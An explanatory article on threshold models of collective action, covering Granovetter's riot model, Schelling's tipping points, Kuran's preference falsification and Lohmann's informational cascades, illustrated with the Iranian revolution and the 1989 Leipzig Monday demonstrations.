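# Threshold models of mass mobilization and whether AI-mediated information could shift them

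## What is a mobilization threshold?

A mobilization threshold is the number or share of other people who must join a protest, strike, riot or revolution before a given person will join. Some people will act alone, some wait for a few others, some wait for half the city, and some never join. Threshold models describe mathematically what happens when people with different thresholds watch one another and decide whether to join. The models apply to both peaceful marches and lynch mobs, so using them implies no judgement about whether mobilization is good. They offer a precise way to study how information from a neighbour, a newspaper or an AI system could change who joins and when.

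### Why anyone joins at all

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who want the same thing won't necessarily act together to get it, even if they are all rational and self-interested. When a government falls, everyone who wanted it gone benefits, including those who stayed home, while the marchers bear the injuries and prison sentences. In a large crowd, one more marcher makes no perceptible difference. Each person therefore gains by letting others take the risk, and if everyone reasons this way, nothing happens. Social scientists call this the collective action problem, and they call staying home while others take the risk "free riding". Olson thought the problem arose even when a group agreed unanimously on its goal and how to reach it. He made exceptions for small groups, in which some voluntary action does occur, and for large groups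 that could coerce their members or offer a separate reward to those who took part.

The economist Gordon Tullock applied the argument to revolutions in 1971, and *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) presents a simplified version of his reasoning. Let V be what a person would gain from a new regime and C the expected cost to her of joining the revolt. The rebels will win without her with probability p₁ and will win only if she joins with probability p₂. Otherwise, the regime will win whether or not she joins. She can expect (p₁ + p₂)V − C if she joins and p₁V if she stays at home, since she also benefits from a victory that others win. The difference is p₂V − C, so her gain from the new regime is weighted by the chance that she personally decides the outcome. If that chance is one in a million, she has to value the new regime at more than a million times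 the expected cost of joining the revolt for joining to be worthwhile.

Yet revolutions have happened with vast numbers of participants, which is why Tullock spoke of a paradox. Olson's solution was a separate reward for those who take part. In the political scientist Samuel Popkin's account of Vietnam, which Courtois and colleagues review, religious and communist organizations helped peasants in court against landlords and helped them get rents reduced, but only if they joined. An organization has to exist before it can offer such rewards, so its founders faced the same unfavourable calculation as everybody else.

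### Where a threshold comes from

In that sum the cost C does not depend on how many people rebel. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) let the costs and benefits of joining vary with the number already taking part, and he let people differ from one another. His usual example was a riot, which becomes less risky to join as it grows because each rioter's chance of arrest falls. To use invented numbers, suppose the police can arrest 50 people. Each rioter's risk of arrest is then one in two in a crowd of 100 and one in a hundred in a crowd of 5,000. A woman who will accept a one-in-ten risk joins once 499 others are there, since she makes the 500th, so her threshold is 499.

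Granovetter defines a threshold more generally, as the point at which a person's perceived benefits of joining exceed the perceived costs. He called people with a threshold of zero "instigators", since they act even if nobody else does, and he assigned 100% to those who would never join. Because these costs are perceived, the woman in the example responds to the risk she believes she is running, which may be very different from the actual risk.

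Two people with the same threshold may have little else in common. A lifelong dissident with small children and an apolitical teenager who enjoys a fight might both have a threshold of fifty. People may also join without approving of what the crowd is doing. Granovetter cited the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think their crimes were right or particularly want to commit them, but went along because they would have lost status by holding back. Thresholds also change with the situation. When police arrive in force, joining becomes riskier for most people, though for a few with a particular ideology the benefits may also increase. Granovetter assumed only that thresholds often stay the same long enough for the number of participants to stabilize.

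Thresholds don't help explain crowds whose members act independently of one another. When it starts to rain and people on a street put up their umbrellas, they are mostly responding to the rain. Granovetter conceded that the model has in effect failed if nearly all thresholds are zero or 100%, because hardly anyone's behaviour then depends on anyone else's.

A threshold can be a number of people or a share of the group. The two coincide in a crowd of 100, but in a city of a million, someone who joins after 25 others is very different from someone who waits for 25% of the others. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that the choice between the two rests on an assumption about the people who have not joined. If a person responds to the number who have joined, those who stay at home have no influence on her, but if she responds to the share,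 they discourage her from joining, for instance because she fears the disapproval of the majority.

### Two almost identical crowds

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. A chain like this, in which each group of joiners brings participation up to the threshold of the next, is called a cascade.

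If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters drops from 100 to 1.

Granovetter suggested that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first square and, in the second, a lone troublemaker breaking a window while solid citizens watched. Both reports would be wrong about the people, who were almost the same in each case. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". He was arguing against sociologists who explained crowds by the norms their members shared or came to share. In his view, explaining what a crowd does requires knowing how its members' choices combine as well as what they want. Macy and Evtushenko extend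 the example to a crowd of 100 people who all have a threshold of 1, with no instigator. Everyone is eager to act but nobody does, and an observer might well think they were content.

These examples assume, unrealistically, that people apply their thresholds exactly and will wait forever for the one missing person. When Macy and Evtushenko simulated crowds whose members occasionally joined too early or failed to join on cue, small gaps in the thresholds mattered much less, especially in large groups. Accidental early joiners could bridge a gap or start a cascade that had no instigator. The two squares therefore show what can happen, but probably exaggerate how often a single person decides the outcome. The warning about dispositions still holds, because even in these simulations a crowd could stall at a level of participation that did not match what its members wanted.

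### Schelling, and why a tipping point is something else

Granovetter took the idea of a behavioural threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, as he acknowledged in a footnote. There were earlier related models, including a 1954 model of voting by Herbert Simon that appears in *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, but Granovetter drew directly on Schelling's work on racial segregation in American housing. Schelling circulated this work in 1969 as a RAND Corporation memorandum and published it as *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). In his model, residents leave a neighbourhood when its racial mix passes the limit of what they will tolerate, and each departure changes the mix for those who remain.

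Schelling reached the warning about dispositions before Granovetter did. He first assumed that people preferred to live apart but tolerated some mixing. He then assumed that they liked mixed neighbourhoods, up to a limit, and found that the same model fit both populations and gave the same results. He also encountered a version of the founders' problem. If a city begins completely segregated and nobody will accept being in a tiny minority, then "somebody has to move first and nobody will". Granovetter started from a state in which nobody has acted and followed the process forward, as a theory of riots must.

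The phrase "tipping point" comes from the same housing research, and people often use it to mean a threshold. But a threshold describes one person, while a tipping point is the level of participation above which a cascade in a group sustains itself. In Granovetter's second square, the tipping point is two rioters, even though the typical person's threshold is near 50. If a passer-by happened to join the instigator, both people with threshold 2 would join, then the people with thresholds 3 and 4, and so on until everyone had joined.

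Schelling saw that confusing an individual's limit with a neighbourhood's tipping point leads to bad predictions. The political scientist Morton Grodzins had written in 1957 that most white Americans had a tipping point, and cited 20% black residents as a common estimate for some eastern cities. In the range of cases Schelling worked through, nothing abrupt had to happen at the typical resident's limit. A neighbourhood could tip far from that limit, depending on how tolerance varied among residents and who was waiting to move in. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, later looked for abrupt changes in census data from 1970 to 2000. They found tipping-like behaviour in most cities, at minority shares of 5% to 20%. These figures describe neighbourhoods and can't be used to infer an individual's tolerance. Likewise, a survey of how many companions the average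 citizen wants before protesting would be little help in predicting when a protest takes off.

### When a bigger crowd keeps people away

Granovetter's riot depends on participants attracting more participants. Economists call actions strategic complements when expecting more participants makes a person more willing to join, and strategic substitutes when it makes a person less willing. Olson's free rider is an example of the second case, because if the march will be huge without her, she can stay at home and still enjoy the result.

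Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, collect reasons why expecting a larger turnout could make people more willing to protest (complements) or less willing (substitutes). A large protest may be safer and more satisfying for each marcher, and those who took part may do better under a new regime. The reasons to expect substitutes are that an extra person may add little once a movement has enough people, a very large protest may provoke a crackdown, and people who want to show friends their commitment prove more by joining when few others do. Recent theory had mostly assumed complements, but their experiment with students deciding whether to join a march in Hong Kong pointed to substitutes. They suspect, reasonably but from only one setting, that substitutes are more likely where a protest is one episode in a long movement or demands rights from a partly democratic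 government, and that complements may prevail in a single confrontation that will end with a dictator's fall or the movement's defeat.

A growing crowd can also draw a person in and later make the same person leave. Granovetter imagined a cautious rioter who joins when half the crowd has joined and leaves when the total passes 90%, because he fears that such a large riot will bring reprisals. Granovetter's basic model cannot represent such people, and a crowd with enough of them may never settle at a stable size. News of a large turnout may therefore not help the organizers.

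### What information could change

The woman who will accept a one-in-ten risk of arrest has a threshold of 499. Something she reads or hears could bring her onto the street in four ways.

It could change her willingness to act. If she comes to care more about the cause and will now accept a one-in-five risk, her threshold drops to 249. It could change the risk she perceives. If she learns that the police can arrest only 25 people, her threshold also drops to 249, though she cares no more than before. It could change perceived turnout, meaning how many others she believes have joined or will join. If she comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that 600 people are out instead of 300, she goes, even though her threshold is still 499. Or it could change her practical ability to coordinate, by telling her which square to go to and when.

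Someone who sees only that she went cannot tell which of these happened. Research on communication and protest has the same problem. Studies have found that the spread of a social network in Russia and of mobile phones in Africa raised turnout, but Cantoni and colleagues note that such studies measure several effects at once, because people learn about the logistics, the state of the world, and who else is going.

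Perceived turnout can differ from actual turnout. Granovetter noted that radicals may overestimate a crowd's size and conservatives may underestimate it. He also noted that people who have decided to act may keep quiet about it, so others may not know that their own thresholds have been passed. People may also hide their opinions, which social scientists call preference falsification.

In *Communication Technology and Protest* (2016), the political scientist Andrew Little used a small model to show that information about discontent and information about logistics can affect protest differently. A citizen protests if her estimate of the regime's unpopularity is at least k/β, where k is the general costliness of protest and β is how precisely she can predict the time, place and tactics that other protesters will choose. Better logistical information raises β, which lowers the threshold and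 makes protest more likely. Better information about grievances can make protest more or less likely, because it must sometimes reveal that the regime is more popular than people had supposed. When complaining becomes easier, citizens also expect to see more complaints, so it takes more of them to change anyone's mind. Little suggested that this difference could explain why researchers had found Chinese censors removing references to collective action but leaving criticism of the government alone.

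Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Protests*, a review of the economic research, likewise report that information technology helps people overcome barriers to coordination. They add that it lowers the threshold at which grievances set off protests, but they use "threshold" more loosely, to mean how much discontent a society needs rather than how many others must protest before a person joins. Little's result also depends on the technology leaving people better informed. If it confuses or misinforms them about what other protesters will do, β falls and the effective cost of protest rises.

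## How can a small change in thresholds produce a large change in turnout?

Suppose better news about the police lowers the thresholds of a few hundred people in a city. Turnout might stay the same, rise by a few hundred, or rise by half the city's population. The result depends mostly on how many other people have thresholds just above the current level of participation, a relationship Granovetter expressed in one short equation.

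### From thresholds to turnout

Divide time into rounds, and let r(t) be the share of the population taking part in round t. F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If 60% of a crowd is rioting now, the rioters in the next round will be exactly those people with thresholds of 60% or less, because that is what a threshold means. So

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

Participation stops changing when the next round's share equals this round's, which happens where F(r) = r. Any such level of participation is an equilibrium, because nobody wants to join or leave.

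The same set of thresholds can have several equilibria. *Threshold Models* (2009), a textbook chapter, gives the example of a group of ten people. One has a threshold of 2, one of 3, two of 4, three of 5, one of 6 and one of 8, and the last will never join. If everyone expects five participants, seven people are willing to take part. Seven participants are enough for eight people to join, eight are enough for nine, and turnout stops at nine. If everyone expects three participants, only two people are willing, then one, then none. If everyone expects four, exactly four take part. The same ten people can therefore settle at zero, four or nine participants.

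Granovetter found these resting points with a graph. The horizontal axis shows current participation, and the vertical axis shows participation in the next round. F is a curve that climbs from left to right, and a 45-degree line marks the points where participation is equal in both rounds. Participation grows where the curve lies above the line and shrinks where it lies below. Each crossing is an equilibrium. A cascade follows a staircase path from the current level up to the curve, across to the line, up to the curve again, and so on until it reaches a crossing.

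Whether a crowd stays at a crossing depends on the slope of F there, which measures how densely thresholds are packed around that level. Suppose ten more people than the equilibrium number turn up by chance. If the slope is 0.6, six extra people are willing to be there in the next round, then about four, then about two, and turnout returns to equilibrium. If the slope is 2, the ten extra people become twenty and then forty. *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand* (Granovetter and Soong, 1986) therefore gives a slope below 1 as the condition for a stable equilibrium. On the graph, the curve passes from above the line to below it at such a point.

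An unstable crossing is a tipping point. In the textbook chapter's example, thresholds are spread evenly between 10% and 60%, so F has a slope of 2 across that range and crosses the line at 20%. A protest that starts with 25% of the population grows to 30%, 40%, 60% and then 100%, while one that starts with 15% shrinks to 10% and then to zero.

A temporary push can therefore have a lasting effect. Granovetter and Soong, writing about shoppers who buy what others buy, pointed out that a firm could cut its price briefly, raise sales past the unstable crossing, and then restore the old price without losing the new customers. Similarly, if the police stayed away for a single day, a protest could grow past its own unstable crossing and remain large after they returned.

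### The jump at 12.2

Granovetter applied the equation to a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 25. He varied only the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the thresholds are. Anyone with a threshold below zero acts as an instigator, and anyone with a threshold above 100 never joins. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the equilibrium number of rioters gradually increases to about six, but just beyond 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100.

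On the graph, when the standard deviation is 12, F crosses the 45-degree line three times, at about 4, about 9 and nearly 100. If nobody is rioting at first, the number of rioters rises to about 4 and stays there. A wider spread gives more people very low thresholds, which raises the lower end of the curve. The stable crossing at 4 then moves up and the unstable crossing at 9 moves down. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, they merge near six rioters, where the curve just touches the line. With any wider spread, the lower part of the curve lies above the line and the only crossing left is the one near 100, so the number of rioters rises to nearly 100.

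Running the equation for standard deviations of 12 and 13 gives these numbers of rioters, rounded to whole people:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 12 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 23 | 45 | 94 |

The two crowds are hard to tell apart. About 10.6% of the first and 12.4% of the second have thresholds of ten or lower. The riots also look similar for a while. From the third round to the sixth, participation in the second crowd grows by only one or two people a round because the curve there is barely above the line, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the riot was petering out.

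Granovetter thought there was "no obvious sociological way to explain" so abrupt a change. It might come from a minor fluctuation in who was present, which nobody would think to name as the cause. But the arithmetic is simple. A wider spread lowers some people's thresholds into the range where the crowd is short of recruits, and raises others' to levels where the crowd does not yet need them. As the standard deviation keeps rising, those higher thresholds pull equilibrium participation down from nearly 100 towards 50, because half the crowd becomes willing to riot alone and the other half unwilling to riot at all.

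More instigators do not guarantee a bigger crowd. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, compare two groups of ten with the same average threshold of 4.5. In the first, the thresholds run from 0 to 9 and all ten people join. In the second, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. The second group has five instigators instead of one, but only those five join.

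### Crowds that gather by chance

Each crowd so far has matched its threshold distribution exactly, but the makeup of a real crowd depends partly on chance. Granovetter imagined a large city in which 1% of the population has each threshold from 0% to 99%, and in which crowds of 100 gather at random. If a crowd had exactly one person at each threshold, everyone in it would riot. But the chance that a random crowd has no instigator, someone with a threshold of 0%, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that it has exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1% is about 14%. So in about half of these crowds, at most one person riots.

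Gatherings in the same city can turn out differently even when nothing about the city changes, so two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of rioting. Granovetter used this to reinterpret work by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman, who had looked for features of American cities that explained their racial disorders between 1961 and 1968. Spilerman found that little mattered except the size of the black population and, much less, whether the city was in the South. He thought the size of the black population mattered because it reflected the number of people disposed to take part. Granovetter suggested that larger communities might instead have had more incidents, and so more chances of drawing a crowd that would start a large riot. If each incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, while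 a city with ten incidents has about a 35% chance. Granovetter offered this as a possible mechanism and did not test it.

Leaders can also change a group's composition on purpose. In another of the textbook chapter's examples, a quarter of a group always takes part, an eighth never does, and participation settles at two thirds. If the leaders expel that eighth, participation rises to 100%. Removing those people from the count raises the share only to 76%, and the rest comes from members who join because they see the higher share. This works only if people respond to the share taking part rather than the number.

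### One instigator in a large population

Granovetter calculated the chances of the two smallest outcomes. In June 2026, the physicist José Fontanari published a formula for the chances of every outcome in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*. He took a population of N people with one instigator and drew everyone else's threshold at random from a distribution F.

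A cascade stops at exactly k people if the instigator and k − 1 others form an unbroken chain of recruitment and the remaining N − k people all have thresholds too high for a crowd of k to recruit them. For a particular set of k − 1 recruits, the chain forms with a probability that Fontanari calls Q_k. Each remaining person has a high enough threshold with probability 1 − F(k/N). The probability that the cascade stops at k is the product of Q_k, one factor of 1 − F(k/N) for each remaining person, and the number of ways to choose the k − 1 recruits.

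Q_k is hard to calculate because the cascade can stop at any point. Fontanari considered a cascade within the group of k alone. It must stop at some size from 1 to k, so the probabilities of these outcomes add up to one. Q_k, the probability that all k people act, is therefore one minus the probabilities of stopping earlier, each of which depends on the Q for a smaller group. The calculation starts from Q₁ = 1, since the instigator always acts, and works upwards. Beyond about 100 people, rounding errors make the results unreliable, so for larger populations he used simulations and approximations derived from the formula.

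For thresholds drawn at random from an even spread, the recursion has a simple solution, Q_k = k^(k−2)/N^(k−1). By this formula, the instigator in a crowd of 100 has a 37% chance of rioting alone and only a 1% chance of being joined by everyone, as in Granovetter's perfect bandwagon. On average, about 12 people riot. In a population of a million, the average is about 1,250, or roughly one person in 800.

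Fontanari then varied the shape of the distribution with two numbers, α and β. A small α means many people have thresholds near zero, and a small β means many have thresholds near 100%. In a very large population, the critical value is α = 1. The reason is easiest to see when β = 1, because F(r) is then r raised to the power α. Suppose 1% of the population is already out. If α is 0.5, that meets the thresholds of 10% of people, and the cascade grows to include everyone. If α is 2, it meets the thresholds of only 0.01%, and the cascade stops.

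When β is below 1, a stubborn group always holds out, and participation grows smoothly from zero as α falls below 1. It grows very slowly at first. With β at 0.5 and α at 0.9, only about one person in a thousand ends up taking part. So crossing a critical value does not always produce a sudden jump in turnout.

When α and β are both above 1, most people have middling thresholds and few are at either extreme. One instigator is then not enough to mobilize a large population, but full participation would also be stable if the crowd reached it. In an August 2026 follow-up under the same title, Ishikawa and Fontanari calculated how large a committed starting group this would take. With α and β both equal to 2, a committed 10% of the population raises total participation to about 17%. A committed one ninth (11.1%) raises it to 25%, and with any more than one ninth, everyone joins.

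Such a precise boundary exists only in an infinite population. In a finite one, chance determines the outcome within a range around the boundary. In this example, the range shrinks with the square root of population size, so it is ten times narrower for a million people than for ten thousand. Fontanari suggests that an organizer or an authority would need to know how far to shift α to secure or prevent a cascade. But neither paper estimates α for a real population, and an error of a percentage point or two in the size of the committed group could reverse the forecast.

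### A little randomness can help

All these crowds consist of people who follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people occasionally made mistakes. They found that these mistakes made the crowd more predictable where Granovetter's model is most sensitive, although they had expected them to make an already unpredictable crowd even less predictable.

They drew thresholds for 100 crowds of 100 people from the normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. They then replaced the strict rule with a probability. A person joined half the time when the crowd had just reached their threshold, and became more likely to join as the crowd grew beyond it. On average, people acted against their thresholds about 3% of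 the time. Within 25 rounds, every crowd had reached full participation.

The equation suggests why. Someone who sometimes joins early and sometimes late behaves as if she drew a new threshold each round, somewhere near her usual one. That widens the effective spread of thresholds in the crowd from a standard deviation of 12.2 to about 15, well past the point where turnout jumps. The randomness moves these crowds away from that point but doesn't eliminate it. Macy and Evtushenko found another region, with too few instigators to start a cascade in the ordinary way, where mistakes made outcomes less predictable because they set off cascades in some crowds and not in others.

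Group size also matters. In groups of ten, outcomes were almost as erratic with mistakes as without them, while groups of 1,000, which have smaller gaps between their thresholds, reached full participation within ten rounds. But each person in these simulations errs independently, and if a false rumour misled thousands of people in the same direction at once, their errors would not average out.

### When people can leave

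In Granovetter's basic model, people who join never leave. Letting them leave when participation falls below their thresholds doesn't change the equilibria. *Effects of mixing in threshold models of social behavior* (Akhmetzhanov, Worden and Dushoff, 2013) has people reconsider one at a time. If a share y is taking part, people join at a rate (1 − y)F(y) and leave at a rate y(1 − F(y)), and the two rates are equal exactly when F(y) = y. But a large protest can now collapse, because if something pushes turnout below the tipping point, it starts a cascade of departures.

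Turnout can keep swinging if some people leave when the crowd gets too big. Granovetter and Soong gave each person a lower threshold for joining and an upper one for dropping out, so the next round's participation is the share of people past their lower threshold minus the share past their upper one. In their example, 45% of men wear narrow ties. That is enough to attract 60% of men but too many for 25% of them, so 35% wear narrow ties in the next round. The curve relating one round's participation to the next can therefore slope downwards. If it crosses the 45-degree line too steeply, participation overshoots and then undershoots without ever settling. It may cycle among two, four or eight levels. With slightly different numbers it can become chaotic, following a fixed rule but looking random. Large swings in turnout from week to week therefore do not show that anyone's views have changed.

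### When thresholds move

Thresholds can also shift while events unfold. Granovetter and Soong studied this through prices, since a price cut lowers everyone's threshold for buying a product. As the price of a new product falls steadily, sales rise gradually and then jump to the whole market, and no price produces sales in the range between. Similarly, steadily growing anger at a government could make protests grow slowly and then suddenly become a mass uprising, with no stable protest of intermediate size.

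Reversing a small change in conditions may not return turnout to its earlier level. *Collective Hysteresis and Multistability in Threshold Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) builds on Kaye's model of the dawn chorus, in which a bird starts to sing once an outside stimulus and the singing of other birds together exceed its threshold. As the stimulus strengthens, the chorus starts abruptly, and the stimulus must then fall well below the level that started the chorus before the singing stops. Physicists call this lag hysteresis. If protests work the same way, a protest set off by a fuel tax may continue after the government withdraws the tax.

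Boudourides also proved that none of this happens when individuals respond only weakly to one another. There is then a single equilibrium, and participation rises and falls with the stimulus. If people mostly make up their own minds, participation should not jump suddenly like this, however angry they become.

### Rival movements

Granovetter's model has one riot to join, but a person with a grievance may be able to choose among parties, marches and militias. *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action*, published by Ishikawa and Fontanari in January 2026, models competing groups. Everyone starts alone. People who are still alone encounter groups at random, join one if it is at least as large as their threshold, and never leave. The researchers varied how resistant the population was, meaning how many people would join only a large group.

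When each person's threshold stayed fixed, low resistance to joining scattered people among many small groups, since they would join almost any group. As resistance rose, people passed over the small groups, and the largest movement grew until it included nearly everyone. When resistance rose slightly further, that movement collapsed because too few people would join a group while it was still small.

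When people drew a new threshold at every encounter, the results were almost the reverse. Low resistance still produced many small groups, but high resistance produced a single movement containing everybody. Nobody was permanently stubborn, and a group with a small lead could attract the next person more easily than its rivals.

Ishikawa and Fontanari conclude that a government that makes protest harder risks uniting a divided opposition before suppressing it. The model shows that this is possible, but its assumptions favour extreme outcomes. Groups cannot merge, split or lose members, and leaders cannot form alliances. Where thresholds keep changing, unity can also take a very long time. At one of the simulated resistance levels, doubling the population roughly quadruples that time, and few governments or movements would stay unchanged for so long.

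## Why can widespread discontent stay hidden, and what brings it out?

Anyone who knew a population's thresholds could use Granovetter's equation to calculate how large a protest would grow. But under a government that punishes dissent, nobody knows them, because people hide the opinions their thresholds depend on. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) reports that a CIA study in September 1977 found Iran to be an island of stability and the Shah's position very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the study treated them as minor disturbances that the police could handle. Sixteen months later the Shah fled the country. The economist Timur Kuran wanted to explain how so many well-informed people could fail to foresee a revolution that seemed inevitable afterwards.

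### Public loyalty and private opinion

Kuran's model has a government, an opposition, and a large population who lead neither. Each person has a private preference x, which ranges from 0 for someone who fully shares the government's programme to 1 for someone who fully shares the opposition's. In public she has to back one side. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards become more valuable as its support grows. Preference falsification also causes her psychological discomfort, which increases with the gap between what she says and what she thinks.

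If she expects a share S of the population to back the opposition, her payoffs are:

- for backing the government, R₀(1 − S) + H(1 − x)
- for backing the opposition, R₁(S) + H(x)

R₀ and R₁ are the rewards each side offers, and H is the satisfaction of being honest. Neither line includes the benefits of a new regime, because Kuran, like Tullock, thought one person had a negligible influence on the outcome. But Kuran's citizen has a reason to rebel that Tullock's lacks, because she gives up the satisfaction of being honest when she stays silent.

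As S grows, backing the opposition becomes more attractive and backing the government less so. Her threshold is the level of S at which the two payoffs are equal. As an invented example, suppose each side's reward equals its share of support, and H is 0.8 times the match between her public and private preferences. Her threshold is then 0.9 − 0.8x. Someone who detests the government (x = 1) speaks out once 10% of the population has done so. Someone in the middle (x = 0.5) waits for 50%, and a devoted supporter of the government (x = 0) waits for 90%.

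If everyone in a population detests the government but will oppose it openly only once at least 10% of the population has done so, they could all continue to support it in public.

Two societies can therefore look equally calm and be in very different condition. In one of Kuran's examples everybody backs the government, the tipping point is 50%, and a successful opposition would end up with 80%. In another everybody also backs the government, but the tipping point is 20% and the opposition would win everyone. Kuran defined a society's revolutionary potential as the size of the possible shift minus the jump needed to start it. That gives 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second, though neither has any visible opposition. (He counted influential people more heavily, so that a lieutenant in the capital moves these shares further than a peasant in a remote village.)

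In Kuran's model, growing hatred of the government can make a revolution possible but cannot start one. He describes a society in which 20% of people want everything the opposition wants, yet nobody openly supports it. That result depends on his assumption that nobody values honesty enough to oppose the government alone. If a few people would, they are Granovetter's instigators, and rising anger could start a cascade by creating more of them.

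A government can start a revolution against itself by making loyalty less rewarding. In the invented example, cutting the reward for loyalty by 0.3 lowers everyone's threshold by 15 percentage points, so the people who hate the government most will oppose it publicly even if no one else does.

News can also start a revolution. Citizens usually know the private views of only a few relatives and close friends, which is a poor basis for judging a country. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, a simulation study of how people form such judgements, found that less mobile societies systematically underestimate the potential for political change. In Kuran's second society, a new source of information would set off a revolution if it convinced people that more than 20% of them backed the opposition, whether or not that was true. Where the government's position is the only equilibrium, even a wildly exaggerated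 report would fail, because people who came out in response would find too few others and go home.

### Iran before and after the fall

Others made the same mistake as the CIA. The Soviet Union supported the Shah until the last few weeks of his reign. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the opposition, publicly predicted the monarchy's collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive. As late as December his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

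Kuran found a good deal of preference falsification in Iran before the revolution. When the Shah formed a new party, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join it, and many later said they had resented having to. Some senior officials criticized the lavish celebrations of 2,500 years of Persian monarchy, but only among family and close friends. The Shah then gave the press more freedom and let civilians facing military tribunals have open trials, apparently to pre-empt US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. Kuran argued that these popular measures helped to bring him down, because they made criticism safer, which let people see how much of it there was. Khomeini organized strikes and demonstrations to persuade the Shah's supporters that he would soon fall. He also told his followers to appeal to soldiers' hearts, even when the soldiers were shooting at them.

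Much of this evidence comes from accounts written after the revolution, when, by Kuran's own argument, people had strong reasons to claim that they had opposed the Shah all along. Some who said they had secretly opposed him in 1977 may have sincerely supported him then. Surprise at the revolution also does not prove that people had been hiding their views. Granovetter's crowds with standard deviations of 12 and 13 would surprise an observer even if everyone in them were frank. The officials' private complaints are better evidence, but there are too few of them to show how common such views were.

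Kuran's explanation of hindsight is more convincing. Once a government has fallen, people voice old grievances and some exaggerated ones, so historians can find evidence for almost any theory. Historians also tend to assume that a great event must have a great cause. Some writers attributed Iran's revolution to disappointment after oil revenues began to decline in 1975. Kuran replied that the economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India, where no revolution followed. He made a similar point about Tunisia to Mounk in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*. Many others had set themselves on fire before the street vendor whose death began the Arab Spring, but a recording of his self-immolation spread widely. Kuran expects revolutions to keep surprising people for the same reasons.

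The new rulers could face a cascade too, because some of the people who cheer them joined late and privately preferred the old order. Kuran thought this helped to explain why revolutionary governments in France, Russia and Iran turned on so many of the people who had brought them to power.

### What the crowds in Leipzig revealed

In Kuran's model, dissent becomes more rewarding as the crowd grows. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann argued that people also learn from a growing crowd how bad their government is. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) examines 42 Monday demonstrations held in the East German city of Leipzig between 1989 and 1991.

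In her theory, each person knows something about the government's faults from experience but doesn't know what others have experienced. Protesting takes time and can be dangerous, so people who turn out show that they think the government is bad enough to justify it. The rest of the public watches the size of the crowd, discounting committed dissidents, who would have marched anyway, and paying attention to moderates. They also compare turnout with what they expected. A march of 5,000 when people expected 500 may do a government more harm than one of 100,000 when they expected 150,000. If turnout is surprisingly high, more people conclude that the government is intolerable and join the next march. Even a very large movement can collapse if turnout is disappointing.

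East Germans had reason to be cautious. In June 1953, half a million of them joined a revolt that the state violently suppressed. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*).

On 25 September 1989, about 5,000 people marched along Leipzig's ring road after peace prayers at St Nicholas' Church. *September 25, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, reports that the police were obviously surprised and did not intervene. The museum's *October 2, 1989* reports that up to 20,000 people marched the next Monday, and that police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs used the worst force yet seen in the city.

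The march of 9 October looked far more dangerous. The German broadcaster DW reports that some 8,000 police and armed troops gathered in Leipzig, where people feared a "Chinese Solution", a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. There were rumours of tanks and an order to shoot. *9 October in Leipzig* estimates that about 70,000 people marched anyway, and the troops did not fire.

EGO's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* gives a turnout of 120,000 for 16 October, and German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* estimates 250,000 a week later. Lohmann puts the peak at more than 300,000 on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell, while Runde Ecke Leipzig's *November 6, 1989* gives a figure of up to 500,000. The crowds clearly grew, but the estimates vary too much to show exactly how fast.

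This growth fits Lohmann's theory. When 70,000 people marched on a night when many expected shooting, the rest of the city learned a lot about how fed up the marchers were. It fits Kuran's theory equally well, because each larger crowd made the next one safer to join. People also learned on 9 October that the state would not shoot, which could have brought them out whatever they thought of its other faults. Lohmann left this kind of learning out of her model, though she acknowledged that a more complex one could include it. To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to change what people believed about turnout while holding everything else constant, as Cantoni and colleagues later tried to do in Hong Kong.

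The end of the marches fits Lohmann's model better than Kuran's. The first series stopped on 18 December after thirteen consecutive Mondays, and four more series followed before the demonstrations died out in 1991. She argues that they faded because they had less and less to reveal. Kuran's model describes which side people support in public, but does little to explain why the winners stop marching.

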